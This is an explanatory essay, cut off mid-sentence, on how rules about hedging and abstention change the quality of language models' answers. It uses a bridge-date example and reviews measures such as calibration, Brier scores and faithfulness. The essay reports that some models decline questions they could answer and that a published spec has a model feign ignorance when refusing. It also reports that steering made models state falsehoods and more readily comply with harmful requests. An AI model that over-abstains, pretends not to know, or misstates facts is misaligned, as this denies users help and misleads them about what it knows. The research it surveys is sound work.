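# How constraints on language models' epistemic behaviour affect the quality of their communication

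## What epistemic constraints are and why they might change communication

An epistemic constraint is a rule about how a language model's statements must relate to what it knows. Two examples are "say so when you are unsure" and "do not answer unless you are confident". Developers impose these rules by writing them into the model's instructions, by training the model to follow them, or by editing its answers afterwards. They usually do so to stop the model from stating falsehoods as facts. The rules may also affect how well the answers communicate, and there are good arguments both that they improve communication and that they worsen it.

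### How a chat model comes to state falsehoods

In the first stage of building a chat model, pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet an assistant. In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train it on requests paired with good replies. They also collect people's preferences between alternative replies and train the model towards the kind people prefer, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

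Pretraining teaches a model how factual statements are usually worded much more thoroughly than it teaches the facts. For example, the training text probably contains thousands of sentences saying that some bridge opened in some year, but perhaps only one, or none, that gives the year for a particular minor bridge. The model will produce a year either way, in the same fluent sentence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a classification error, in which ordinary statistical pressure makes a model produce some false statements when it cannot tell true ones from plausible false ones. A 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues goes further, showing, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises it, that no language model can be free of such errors on every possible input. That would leave managing and disclosing them as the practical goal.

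The later stages of training tend to reinforce the habit of guessing, although they could correct it. Kalai and colleagues blame the way most tests of language models are graded. If a right answer earns a point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know", and developers tune their models to do well on tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so preference training also reinforces guessing. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) say there is growing evidence that models finish pretraining with a fairly good internal signal of their own uncertainty and that later training degrades it. If they are right, an epistemic constraint could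 draw on that signal.

A test that the Columbia Journalism Review ran in March 2025 gives an idea of how an unconstrained chatbot could behave. The magazine gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. Models have changed a good deal since then, but this is the pattern that epistemic constraints are meant to prevent.

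### Three constraints and one bridge

Three constraints matter here. The first is to hedge in proportion to confidence, using words such as "probably" to mark a claim as less than certain. The second is to decline to answer whenever confidence falls below some threshold. The third is to claim only as much detail as the model knows. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gives an example of the third constraint (OpenAI, 2025). Asked how many species of megafauna died out in the last ice age, the model may say "over 100" or "100-150", but "127" counts as a violation. Ulmer and colleagues note that people tend to hear round numbers as approximate and a number like 127 as exact.

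Suppose someone asks when a certain bridge opened, and the model is 60% sure that it was 1931. This means that if someone asked it ten times in fresh conversations, it would answer 1931 six times and 1926, 1930, 1932 and 1933 once each. Suppose too that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that its most common answer is right for 60 out of 100 questions like this one.

The model can answer without hedging: "It opened in 1931." The reader gets an exact date but no sign that it has a 40% chance of being wrong. If the model answers all 100 questions this way, it gives 60 correct dates and 40 wrong ones, and the reader can't tell which are which.

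A model can hedge by saying "Probably 1931, but I'm not certain." This gives the reader the same date as an unhedged answer, and a reason to check it. But it doesn't list the other candidates, so someone who doubts 1931 doesn't know whether to look a year away or a decade away.

"The early 1930s" is less precise than an exact year but more likely to be true, since nine of the ten repeated answers fit it. It is precise enough for someone sorting old photographs by decade, but almost useless to someone planning the bridge's centenary. The reader also doesn't learn that the model gave one year more often than any other.

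The model can also decline to answer. It then says nothing false, but the reader learns neither the date nor that the model had a decent candidate for it. Yona and colleagues use the same 60% figure to point out that a model that declines the whole group of questions to avoid the 40 errors also loses the 60 correct answers. They call this loss the utility tax.

A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Refusing a harmful request serves a different purpose, and an evaluation that counts the two together will confuse ignorance with caution. But *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as any refusal to answer, whether the reason lies in the question, the model's knowledge or human values, and counts expressions of uncertainty as partial abstention. A figure for "abstention" from work that uses this definition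 may therefore include refusals of harmful requests and hedged answers.

The wording of an answer does not always show whether it is a refusal or an abstention. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model that if a direct answer would reveal certain hazardous or confidential information, it should reply as if it did not know. One of the approved replies, to a question about combining chemicals into a weapon, begins "I'm not aware of any such applications". This reply is a refusal worded as an abstention, so a search for phrases like "not aware" would misclassify it.

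### Confidence, wording and truth

How firmly a model holds to an answer, how sure the wording sounds, and whether the answer is true can vary separately.

Intrinsic uncertainty is how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked the same question again. Yona and colleagues measure its opposite, intrinsic confidence, as the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the one under examination. In the same set of ten answers, "1931" scores 0.6 and "the early 1930s" scores 0.9, so the model can honestly state the less specific claim more firmly. Linguistic uncertainty is how unsure the wording makes the model sound. Its opposite is decisiveness, the probability a reader would give to the claim based only on the language of the response. Researchers usually have a second language model, called an LLM judge, estimate this probability.

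A response's faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence across its claims. If a model's intrinsic confidence in "It opened in 1931" is 0.60 but the wording sounds 95% sure, the score is 1 − |0.95 − 0.60| = 0.65. A hedge that sounds 60% sure would score 1. Raw scores can be misleadingly high for a model that happens to be confident about most things, so Yona and colleagues prefer an average that gives every level of confidence equal weight. On this measure, wording unrelated to confidence would score 0.5. They report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so a hedge from one of these models is weak evidence of how confident it is in the claim.

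Judging whether an answer is faithful doesn't involve checking when the bridge opened. If the model answers 1931 ten times out of ten and the true year is 1934, an unhedged answer of 1931 is perfectly faithful but wrong. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes, and their remedy is more knowledge, since better hedging would not catch them. They also think faithfulness is more achievable than accuracy, because everything it requires is inside the model.

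A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 60% of the claims to which it gives 60% confidence are correct. A calibrated model can still fail to show which of its answers are wrong. If a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and reports 60% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a reader tell the 40 wrong answers from the 60 correct ones.

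That model lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The model that always reports 60% produces only ties, so it scores 0.5, the same as chance. Suppose another model also gets 60 of the 100 right, but reports 90% on half the questions, where 45 of its 50 answers are correct, and 30% on the other half, where 15 of 50 are. It is equally well calibrated, but its AUROC is about 0.81, and a reader can rely on the 90% answers and check the 30% answers. Yona and colleagues read published results for realistic factual questions as falling mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, where 1.0 is perfect separation.

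The model that always states 60% confidence usually fails on faithfulness too, because it gives the same confidence for answers it would repeat every time and answers it would change if asked again. A rule that makes a model attach "I may be wrong" to every answer has the same effect. The model can still look reasonably well calibrated on a chart, but the caveat doesn't help readers judge how reliable a particular answer is.

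### Why developers want such rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, lists calibration as a component of honesty. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has", so underclaiming is a fault as well as overclaiming. Anthropic sets a higher standard of honesty than many people hold each other to, partly because as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what these systems tell them, both for safety and for healthy public debate. Claude also talks with so many people that a seemingly harmless lapse in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The honesty norms also explicitly rule out deliberately vague or non-committal answers given to avoid controversy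 or placate people, even though such answers can appear modest.

OpenAI's reasons in the October 2025 Spec are more practical. As a rule of thumb, the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The case for doing so is stronger when the model is less certain or a wrong answer could cause more harm. By default, the model should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

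The best answer about the bridge depends not only on that ranking but also on how bad each error is, which varies with the reader and the task. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from best to worst. With a 60% chance of being right, the flat answer averages 2.4 points, the hedged answer 2.2 and declining 2. If a confident error does real damage and scores −4 instead of 0, the flat answer drops to 0.8 and hedging is best. If a hedged error also scores 0 instead of 1, the hedged answer drops to 1.8 and declining is best. The outcomes rank in the same order in all three cases.

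OpenAI has since revised the Spec, in August 2026 and again on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October revision, which reorganises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

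In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec and found overall compliance between 72% and 89%. They warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, and the figures cover much more than honesty, but the results are reason enough not to assume that a model follows a rule just because its developer published it.

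### Two opposed expectations

One might expect these constraints to make answers vaguer and less useful. Each hedge takes some of the reader's attention, and a model that abstains gives no answer. Product teams evidently worry about this. In its *Model Release Notes* for March 2026, OpenAI says that it responded to user feedback by updating one of its chat models to cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", all of which can interrupt a conversation. The list includes overly declarative phrasing, so the update was not aimed only at hedging. Wen and colleagues also cite two studies in which training models to abstain made them decline questions they should have answered.

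Hedging words are also imprecise. Ulmer and colleagues review research showing that people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Even if a model's words faithfully reflected its uncertainty, a reader could still infer the wrong probability.

The opposite expectation is that constraints make answers more useful, because they show the reader which parts to rely on. Yona and colleagues compare the model to a doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis still being tested, not for knowing everything. Some object that users prefer confident answers. Yona and colleagues reply that faithful hedging is not meant for creative work, and that in a long answer the model can flag only the uncertain parts, such as one date or one line of code. Studies of people offer some support for this expectation. Ulmer and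 colleagues report that confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility once they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge holds up better.

The reply about local hedges describes what a well-behaved model could do. It depends on hedges being attached to the shaky claims, which the faithfulness scores above suggest often doesn't happen, and on readers responding sensibly when it does. The two camps expect different responses to "Probably 1931, but I'm not certain." On the gloomier view, readers discount the date or give up on the answer, even though such answers are right six times in ten. On the hopeful view, readers use the date where a mistake would hardly matter and look it up where a mistake would be serious.

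## Choosing a measure of communication quality

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described what people expect of each other in conversation. His cooperative principle is that each speaker should contribute what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided it into four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner).

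An epistemic constraint tightens Grice's maxim about evidence. Grice did not say how much evidence is adequate, but a rule such as "do not answer unless you are 80% sure" sets a threshold. When such a rule harms communication, it usually does so by violating the maxim of Quantity, because the answer gives less information than the reader needs. For example, a model that is 60% sure what year a bridge opened can't give the year to a reader who asks for it.

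Grice called this a clash, and his example resembles the broader answer about the bridge. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than the questioner needs, so they infer that the speaker doesn't know the town. A reader could likewise infer from "the early 1930s" that the model couldn't give the exact year. But a reader who thinks the model rounded the date for convenience won't infer this, because the inference assumes that the model would have given the year if it could.

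A hedged answer still gives the year and adds a few words about how reliable it is, so its only drawback may be some loss of brevity. An abstention gives up Grice's maxim of Quantity altogether to protect his maxim of Quality. A refusal is closer to what Grice called opting out, where the speaker makes it plain that they are unwilling to say more.

Grice thought that saying something false was a worse fault than being long-winded, but he didn't say how to weigh missing information against false information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) reviews later critics, who either find his maxims too loosely worked out or derive them from a more general principle of relevance. Neither response includes a weighting. In practice, evaluators choose one when they pick a measure, often without noticing.

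### Ratings and satisfaction

The easiest measure to collect is a rating: the evaluator asks a person or an LLM judge how helpful or comprehensive an answer is, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 7. This records an opinion of the text. Most raters don't know when a particular bridge opened, so they would give "The bridge opened in 1931" the same score whether it is true or false. Comprehensiveness ratings also penalize any rule that removes material from answers, even if the material was wrong. Human raters and LLM judges also have biases. Ratings are most suitable for qualities that can be judged from the text alone, such as whether an explanation is easy to follow, or when the evaluator gives raters the correct facts.

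Satisfaction measures what the person who asked the question thinks of the answer. That person knows what the answer was for, which a hired rater has to guess, but usually can't tell at the time whether it was right. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations of library reference services measure accuracy and user satisfaction separately.

Clark and colleagues draw on the philosophy of knowledge to list ten requirements for a model's answers that users find hard to specify, including when the model should abstain, how it should hedge, how many viewpoints it should cover, and how to check its citations. They also give each user a tolerance for the trade-off between error and ignorance, from 0 for as few false statements as possible to 1 for as much coverage as possible. This is again the trade-off between Quality and Quantity, now set separately for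 each user.

The list of ten problems was tested on 128 sets of custom instructions that people had posted on Reddit. Custom instructions are standing requests that a chatbot applies to every conversation. A language model labelled them and two experts checked the labels. About 92% of the instructions dealt with at least one of the ten problems, and 80% dealt with several. Most commonly, users switched off a default behaviour, often a hedge or an abstention, as in "Skip disclaimers about your expertise level". Other users told the model to challenge them and look for faults in what they said.

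Custom instructions posted on Reddit that ask models to drop stock disclaimers are good evidence that some people find caveats irritating. They can't show how many, because people who post such instructions are unusual, and someone who is content with the model's hedges has no reason to write an instruction about them. A request to drop stock disclaimers also doesn't imply that the user would rather not know that a particular date is doubtful. An average satisfaction score mixes people with very different tolerances for caveats, so it helps to ask users about their tolerance before they see any answers. Satisfaction is the right measure of whether people will put up with a constraint, but it doesn't show whether the constraint leaves them better informed.

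### Counting what is in the text

Another approach is to split the unconstrained answer into separate factual claims and count how many remain in the constrained one. The evaluator has to decide beforehand whether "probably 1931" counts as keeping the claim "1931", and whether "the early 1930s" does. The count gives vital and trivial claims equal weight. It also doesn't distinguish between removing false claims and removing true ones unless the evaluator checks each claim and reports the two groups separately.

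Checking only the share of claims that are true can mislead in the other direction. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, had models write short biographies of 500 people, then used a language model to split them into claims and check them against Wikipedia. To their surprise, a model trained to state its confidence had a larger share of true claims than a model trained specifically to be factual. They attributed this to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. In the sample they print, about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model trained for factuality gives five exact years, while a model trained to state its confidence gives only "the past few decades". Evaluators who report the share of true claims should therefore also report the number of claims and how specific they are. Counting claims is most useful for long answers, when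 the aim is to find out what a rule removes and there is no budget for readers.

It is also possible to count wording. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compares the rhetorical weight of a text with the evidence it signals. The method counts three things per sentence: rhetorical devices, such as three-part lists and rhetorical questions; genuine markers of evidence or doubt, such as "may" or "some studies suggest"; and performed hesitancy, meaning phrases that sound thoughtful without identifying any particular doubt. Form-meaning divergence is then

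(rhetorical devices × performed hesitancy) ÷ (genuine markers + 1).

Bakhshi applied this to 225 argumentative texts, of which human experts, human non-experts and a group of four language models each wrote 75. The average divergence was 0.009 for experts, 0.012 for non-experts and 0.017 for the models. The models' texts contained about twice as much performed hesitancy as those of either human group, at 0.114 instances per sentence against 0.057 and 0.058. The models' rate of genuine markers was 0.242 per sentence, between the experts' 0.283 and the non-experts' 0.182.

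These figures call for caution because a language model did the annotation, and Bakhshi did not establish how well it agreed with human coders. The prompts also told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, an instruction the human authors did not have. Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced the models' performed hesitancy, but the instruction could just as easily have increased it.

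A more basic problem is that the formula multiplies by performed hesitancy, so any text with none of it gets a perfect score of zero, however overblown. One of Bakhshi's own examples of overclaiming begins "Without question" and says that lack of sleep "destroys" the brain's capacity to retain what it has learned. An essay of such sentences would get a perfect score. The formula also doesn't involve checking any evidence, so adding "may" to a well-established fact improves the score. The separate counts of performed hesitancy and genuine markers are more useful. If a hedging instruction doubles the performed hesitancy in a model's answers and leaves the genuine markers unchanged, it has probably added padding.

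### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is behaviour. A person can say they trust a chatbot but look up a date it gives, or say they distrust it but use the date because checking would take too long. Questionnaires measure trust, but measuring reliance requires recording whether people accept, check or reject each answer.

Higher trust isn't automatically better. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding citations to answers raised people's trust even when the citations were random. B Murthy and Sanneman (2025), in *LLMs Need to Go Beyond Computational Confidence Metrics to Establish Trust*, argue that current trust scores are not enough to tell whether a system deserves trust. Reported trust is worth recording when the attitude itself matters, such as when testing whether hedging puts people off a service, but it is a poor substitute for observing what people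 do. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), placing hedges on exactly the wrong turns cut acceptance by 25 percentage points, perceived confidence by 50 points and estimated correctness by 17.

More reliance isn't always better either, because the answer may be wrong. *LACIE* (2024), which trains a model on how a simulated listener reacts to its answers, ranks the outcomes sensibly: accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one are equally good, rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst. Counting each of these four outcomes is much more informative than measuring an overall acceptance rate.

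Chat logs measure reliance less precisely but on a much larger scale. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) had a language model classify 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations in real conversations. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. They count every other reply as accepting, even if the user looked the answer up elsewhere without saying so. Answers with uncertain wording drew slightly more requests for support, relative to acceptance, after adjustment for factors such as topic and answer length, but the logs can't show whether the wording caused the difference. Logs are useful for detecting changes in behaviour after an update. To learn whether people relied on the right answers, an evaluator needs a task with known answers and a record of what people looked up.

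### What readers can predict afterwards

Band and colleagues judge a text by what its readers can do with it later. Suppose a model writes a paragraph about a town's history. A month later, someone who has read it needs to know when the town's bridge opened, and considers several years with a probability for each. In their notation, z is the text, x is the later question, and f(x, z) is the reader's forecast, a set of probabilities over possible answers. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the forecasts are calibrated. In one version of the definition, this means that for every answer y and every probability β,

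Pr(y is correct | the reader gives y probability β) = β.

If a model's texts are calibrated for their readers, answers that those readers give a 40% chance should be correct 40% of the time. The strictest version of this requirement covers the probabilities readers give to all the possible answers jointly, and the weakest covers only the answer they think most likely. Calibration here depends on both the model and the reader, so the same text can be calibrated for an expert but not for a novice.

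Band and colleagues chose this definition because calibrated forecasts let people work out what a decision is likely to cost. Suppose a town would lose £10,000 by celebrating the bridge's centenary in the wrong year, and a proper search of the archives costs £1,000. A reader who comes away 95% sure of 1931 expects to lose £500 by skipping the search, so they skip it. But if the model is right only 60% of the time, the expected loss is actually £4,000, and a reader who came away 60% sure would pay for the search.

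To test the idea, they trained Llama 2 7B, a small model even then, to write paragraphs that helped a simulated reader give a high probability to the correct answer. Human and simulated readers then used the paragraphs to answer trivia questions. Their forecasts were considerably better calibrated than those of readers given paragraphs from a model trained for factuality, and at least as accurate. Readers were told to ignore anything they already knew. This isolates the effect of the text, but outside the experiment, readers' own knowledge protects them from some errors.

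Calibration alone is not enough, as Band and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can achieve it by giving every claim the same confidence. A better measure is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If readers took the stated confidence at face value, the calibrated model described earlier that always gives 60% confidence would score 0.24, and the one that gives 90% on half the questions and 30% on the rest would score 0.15.

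A forecast score also needs a comparison with readers who haven't seen the text. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and LLM judges to predict a model's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanations. On average, the explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted fairly well without them and so had less room to improve. An evaluator who tested only one kind of reader could easily mistake the reader's ability for a property of the text.

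The model that writes the text shouldn't know which question the reader will have to answer, or it can tailor the text to that question. In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), one model writes a note about a passage without seeing the question, and a reader model then answers a multiple-choice question from the note alone. This design is easy to copy with human readers.

Later research has mostly kept calibration as a measure but left out the reader's decisions. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, reviewed 40 methods for conveying a model's uncertainty to users and complained that human studies are rare. Of the 22 test sets these methods commonly used, only two contained realistic questions that people find hard, and none involved decisions with serious consequences. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise reports that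 researchers score confidence far more often than decisions. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, also consider calibration insufficient and add tests of coherence, faithfulness and usefulness.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence that a sentence conveys as a spread of probabilities, because readers can interpret the same sentence differently. A sentence that everyone reads as 65% is different from one that half the readers take as 40% and half as 90%. The paper's "faithfulness" measure compares readers' impressions with the truth, not with the model's own uncertainty. Language models rated the hedging phrases, so the spread may not match that of human readers. If the claim is right 60% of the time, readers who all say 65% have a Brier score of 0.24, while the divided readers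 average 0.31. This difference shows up when each reader is scored separately but not when their average forecast is scored, because that average is 65% in both cases.

### Scoring the four bridge answers

The table scores the four answers about the bridge. The ratings in the first, third and fourth rows are invented, and the last three rows follow from invented assumptions about readers. Suppose that, over 100 bridges like this one, the model's exact year is right for 60 and its broader answer for 90. Readers accept the flat answer without checking 90% of the time, and after reading it they put the chance of the exact year at 95% and the chance of the 1930s at 99%. They accept the hedged answer 50% of the time and put the chances at 65% and 75%. They accept the broader answer 80% of the time and put the chances at 20% and 90%. After reading the declining answer, they put the chances at 10%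 and 50%.

| Measure | "It opened in 1931" | "Probably 1931, but I'm not certain" | "The early 1930s" | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Exact year kept | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Reported trust (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| False answers accepted, per 100 (lower is better) | 36 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
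| Brier score, "Was it 1931?" (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Brier score, "Was it the 1930s?" (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Each of the four answers ranks first on at least one row. Declining ranks first on false answers accepted, but only because that row doesn't count the right answers readers accept. They accept 54 right answers per 100 from the flat reply, 30 from the hedged one, 72 from the broader one and none from the model that declines. The two Brier rows use the same readers and texts, but the hedged answer falls from first to third when the question changes from the year to the decade.

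### Fixing the measure in advance

The choice of measure should start from what readers will do with the answer. In the bridge example, that determines whether to ask them about the year or the decade. For a constraint on factual answers in general, the accuracy of readers' forecasts is usually the best primary measure, because it falls both when a text misleads readers and when it tells them too little. The questions should be ones that people would really ask a model and can't easily answer unaided, preferably ones where a mistake would matter.

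A good primary measure allows a constraint to either improve or worsen the score. Counting false answers accepted can't reveal the harm done by a model that always declines to answer, because that model gets a perfect score. The share of original claims kept can't show a constraint's benefits, because an unconstrained answer keeps all of its own claims by definition. Both are useful as secondary measures, alongside one that can capture the effect each misses.

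All of this has to happen before anyone sees the results, because an evaluator with seven measures has seven chances to find an effect that isn't there. If the constraint had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% significance test would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Measures of the same answers tend to be correlated, so the exact figure will differ, but the risk remains. Biswas and Lin took two precautions that smaller studies can also take. They fixed their lists of uncertain phrases before modelling how users responded, and they corrected for the number of comparisons.

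The written plan should name one primary measure, the readers, the comparison, the treatment of abstentions, and the smallest difference that would change anyone's decision. For the centenary, the primary measure might be the average Brier score of readers' forecasts for the exact year, compared with the average for readers who saw no answer. An abstention would count like any other text, and an improvement of less than 0.02 would count as no improvement. The evaluator would still report satisfaction, trust and the other measures, whatever the results, but a good result on one of them could not replace a bad result on the forecasts.

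## Imposing a constraint and checking that it took hold

Suppose readers given hedged answers about bridges forecast the opening years no better than readers given unhedged ones. Hedges may not help readers, or the model may have hedged the answers it was sure of and not the ones it was unsure of, in which case no reader could have benefited. The forecasts would look the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to check how the constraint changed the answers before showing them to anyone. If the check fails, the experiment can still test what this particular instruction does, but not what good hedging does for readers.

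### Five ways to impose a constraint

The simplest method is an instruction in the prompt. Yeh and colleagues, for example, told models to convey any uncertainty "by precisely hedging this answer". An instruction doesn't change what the model knows, but it can easily change the length and format of its answers, and how often it answers at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (three training stages of each of four models) on short factual questions, with a rule to abstain if the chance of being right was below 75%. On average they abstained 20% of the time. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. It was 9% when the added line asked for brevity instead, and 55% when the prompt permitted abstention but gave no threshold. A fair comparison therefore needs a second prompt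 that matches the first in length and format and leaves out only the epistemic rule.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on example answers that follow the rule, so the model also learns whatever else those examples have in common. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tried an earlier method that teaches hedging with simple sentence templates. The trained models repeated the same phrases and sentence structures. The method also cut the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 55% to 38%.

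In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This also changes any other behaviour that raises the score. Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers as well as honest confidence, to stop accuracy from falling, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31% to about 40%. Readers might therefore do better with the trained model because it gives more correct answers, not because it hedges. An evaluator can control for this by comparing only questions on which both versions gave the same answer, but this excludes every question where training changed the answer.

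A second model can also rewrite the finished answer to change only how sure the answer sounds. This is the best way to hold the content fixed, since the first model has already chosen it. But the second model adds its own style and can change the meaning by mistake. Yeh and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve the meaning, and used another model to check whether it had. It would also help to have the same rewriting model rephrase the comparison answers without changing how sure they sound, so that both groups of readers see its style.

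Steering changes the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. Researchers average the activations over each of two sets of prompts, such as answerable and unanswerable questions, and take the difference between the averages. Adding this difference while the model is answering pushes it towards abstaining, and subtracting it pushes it towards answering. The method requires access to the model's internals and can change more than the intended behaviour. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports steering three models into abstaining on 88–93% of trivia questions that they had been willing to answer. One question was who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. Instead of naming Cleopatra, the steered Llama model falsely replied that there was no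 record of such a person, and the steered Gemma model called it a trick question and falsely claimed that neither man had children. Steering away from abstention also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so anyone who uses this method should test behaviour well outside the topic of the experiment.

### Estimating how sure the model is

To check a hedging rule, the evaluator estimates the model's intrinsic uncertainty, scores the wording, and compares the two. To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator repeats the question in fresh conversations and finds the share of new answers that don't contradict the original, as in the bridge example. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026), an LLM judge decides which new answers contradict the original.

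Liu and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.1 8B, before any special training, answers that the architect Joseph Urban was born in Zara and states 98% confidence. When asked repeatedly, it also gives the correct answer, Vienna, as well as Budapest, Ljubljana, Potsdam and Trieste. Its intrinsic confidence in Zara is 0.15.

The model has to run with some randomness, because at the most deterministic setting it would give nearly the same answer every time and appear certain of everything. Yeh and colleagues used 20 repeats, which gives a rough estimate. If the true figure is 60%, the estimate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

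The safest way to estimate a model's confidence is to leave the rule out of the prompt. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured confidence before they offered any option to abstain. When they measured it again under an instruction to abstain below some threshold, the readings already reflected the instruction. They derived confidence from the probabilities a model gave to multiple-choice options. Estimating it from repeated answers requires the same precaution, because a rule can turn some of those answers into abstentions. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can change the confidence itself, so a trained model needs its own set of repeated answers.

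### Scoring the wording

The second step is to score how sure each answer sounds, from 0 to 1, regardless of whether it is right. People are the natural judges, but they need careful instructions. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters sorted answers into hedged, qualified and assertive. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.498 at first, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 1.0 after they reread the definitions and sorted the answers again.

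Researchers can also use human ratings to train an automatic scorer. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 800 passages, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and scientific writing, and trained models on them. Their method had less than half the squared error of earlier ones. Individual raters' scores correlated at roughly 0.7 with the group average, so even a perfect scorer would predict only how a typical reader perceives a sentence.

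Yeh and colleagues used LLM judges to measure how confident each answer sounded. Three small models each scored every answer three times, using a list of common hedges and how confident people had found each one. On a separate set of statements, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.85.

Their instructions to the judges also show why abstentions need separate treatment. Judges were to score a firm statement that there is too little information to answer near 100, but a random guess or abstention near 0. Both scores make some sense, because a model that replies "I don't know" can be quite sure of its ignorance while having no confidence in any answer. It is cleaner to count abstentions separately and score the wording of only the remaining replies. A search for set phrases won't find every abstention. In Moon's main test, an LLM grader counted about 20% of replies as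 abstentions, but in well over a third of these, the abstention was not stated in the first sentence.

A scorer that works in English may fail in other languages. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages what range of confidence they heard in various answers. The average range was more than 20 percentage points wide in every language. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the most tentative answers than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers heard less in the firmest ones. The exact figures are uncertain because each language had only seven to ten usable raters, but they are a good reason to check the scorer against native speakers.

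### Comparing them answer by answer

Liu and colleagues measure faithfulness during training as the share of sentences whose stated confidence falls close enough to the intrinsic confidence:

F = (number of answers with |c − g| < τ) ÷ N.

Here c is the confidence expressed, g is the intrinsic confidence, τ is the largest gap the evaluator will tolerate, and N is the number of answers. They apply it to numerical confidence, but it works equally well with scores for wording. Suppose a model gives these three answers about our bridge:

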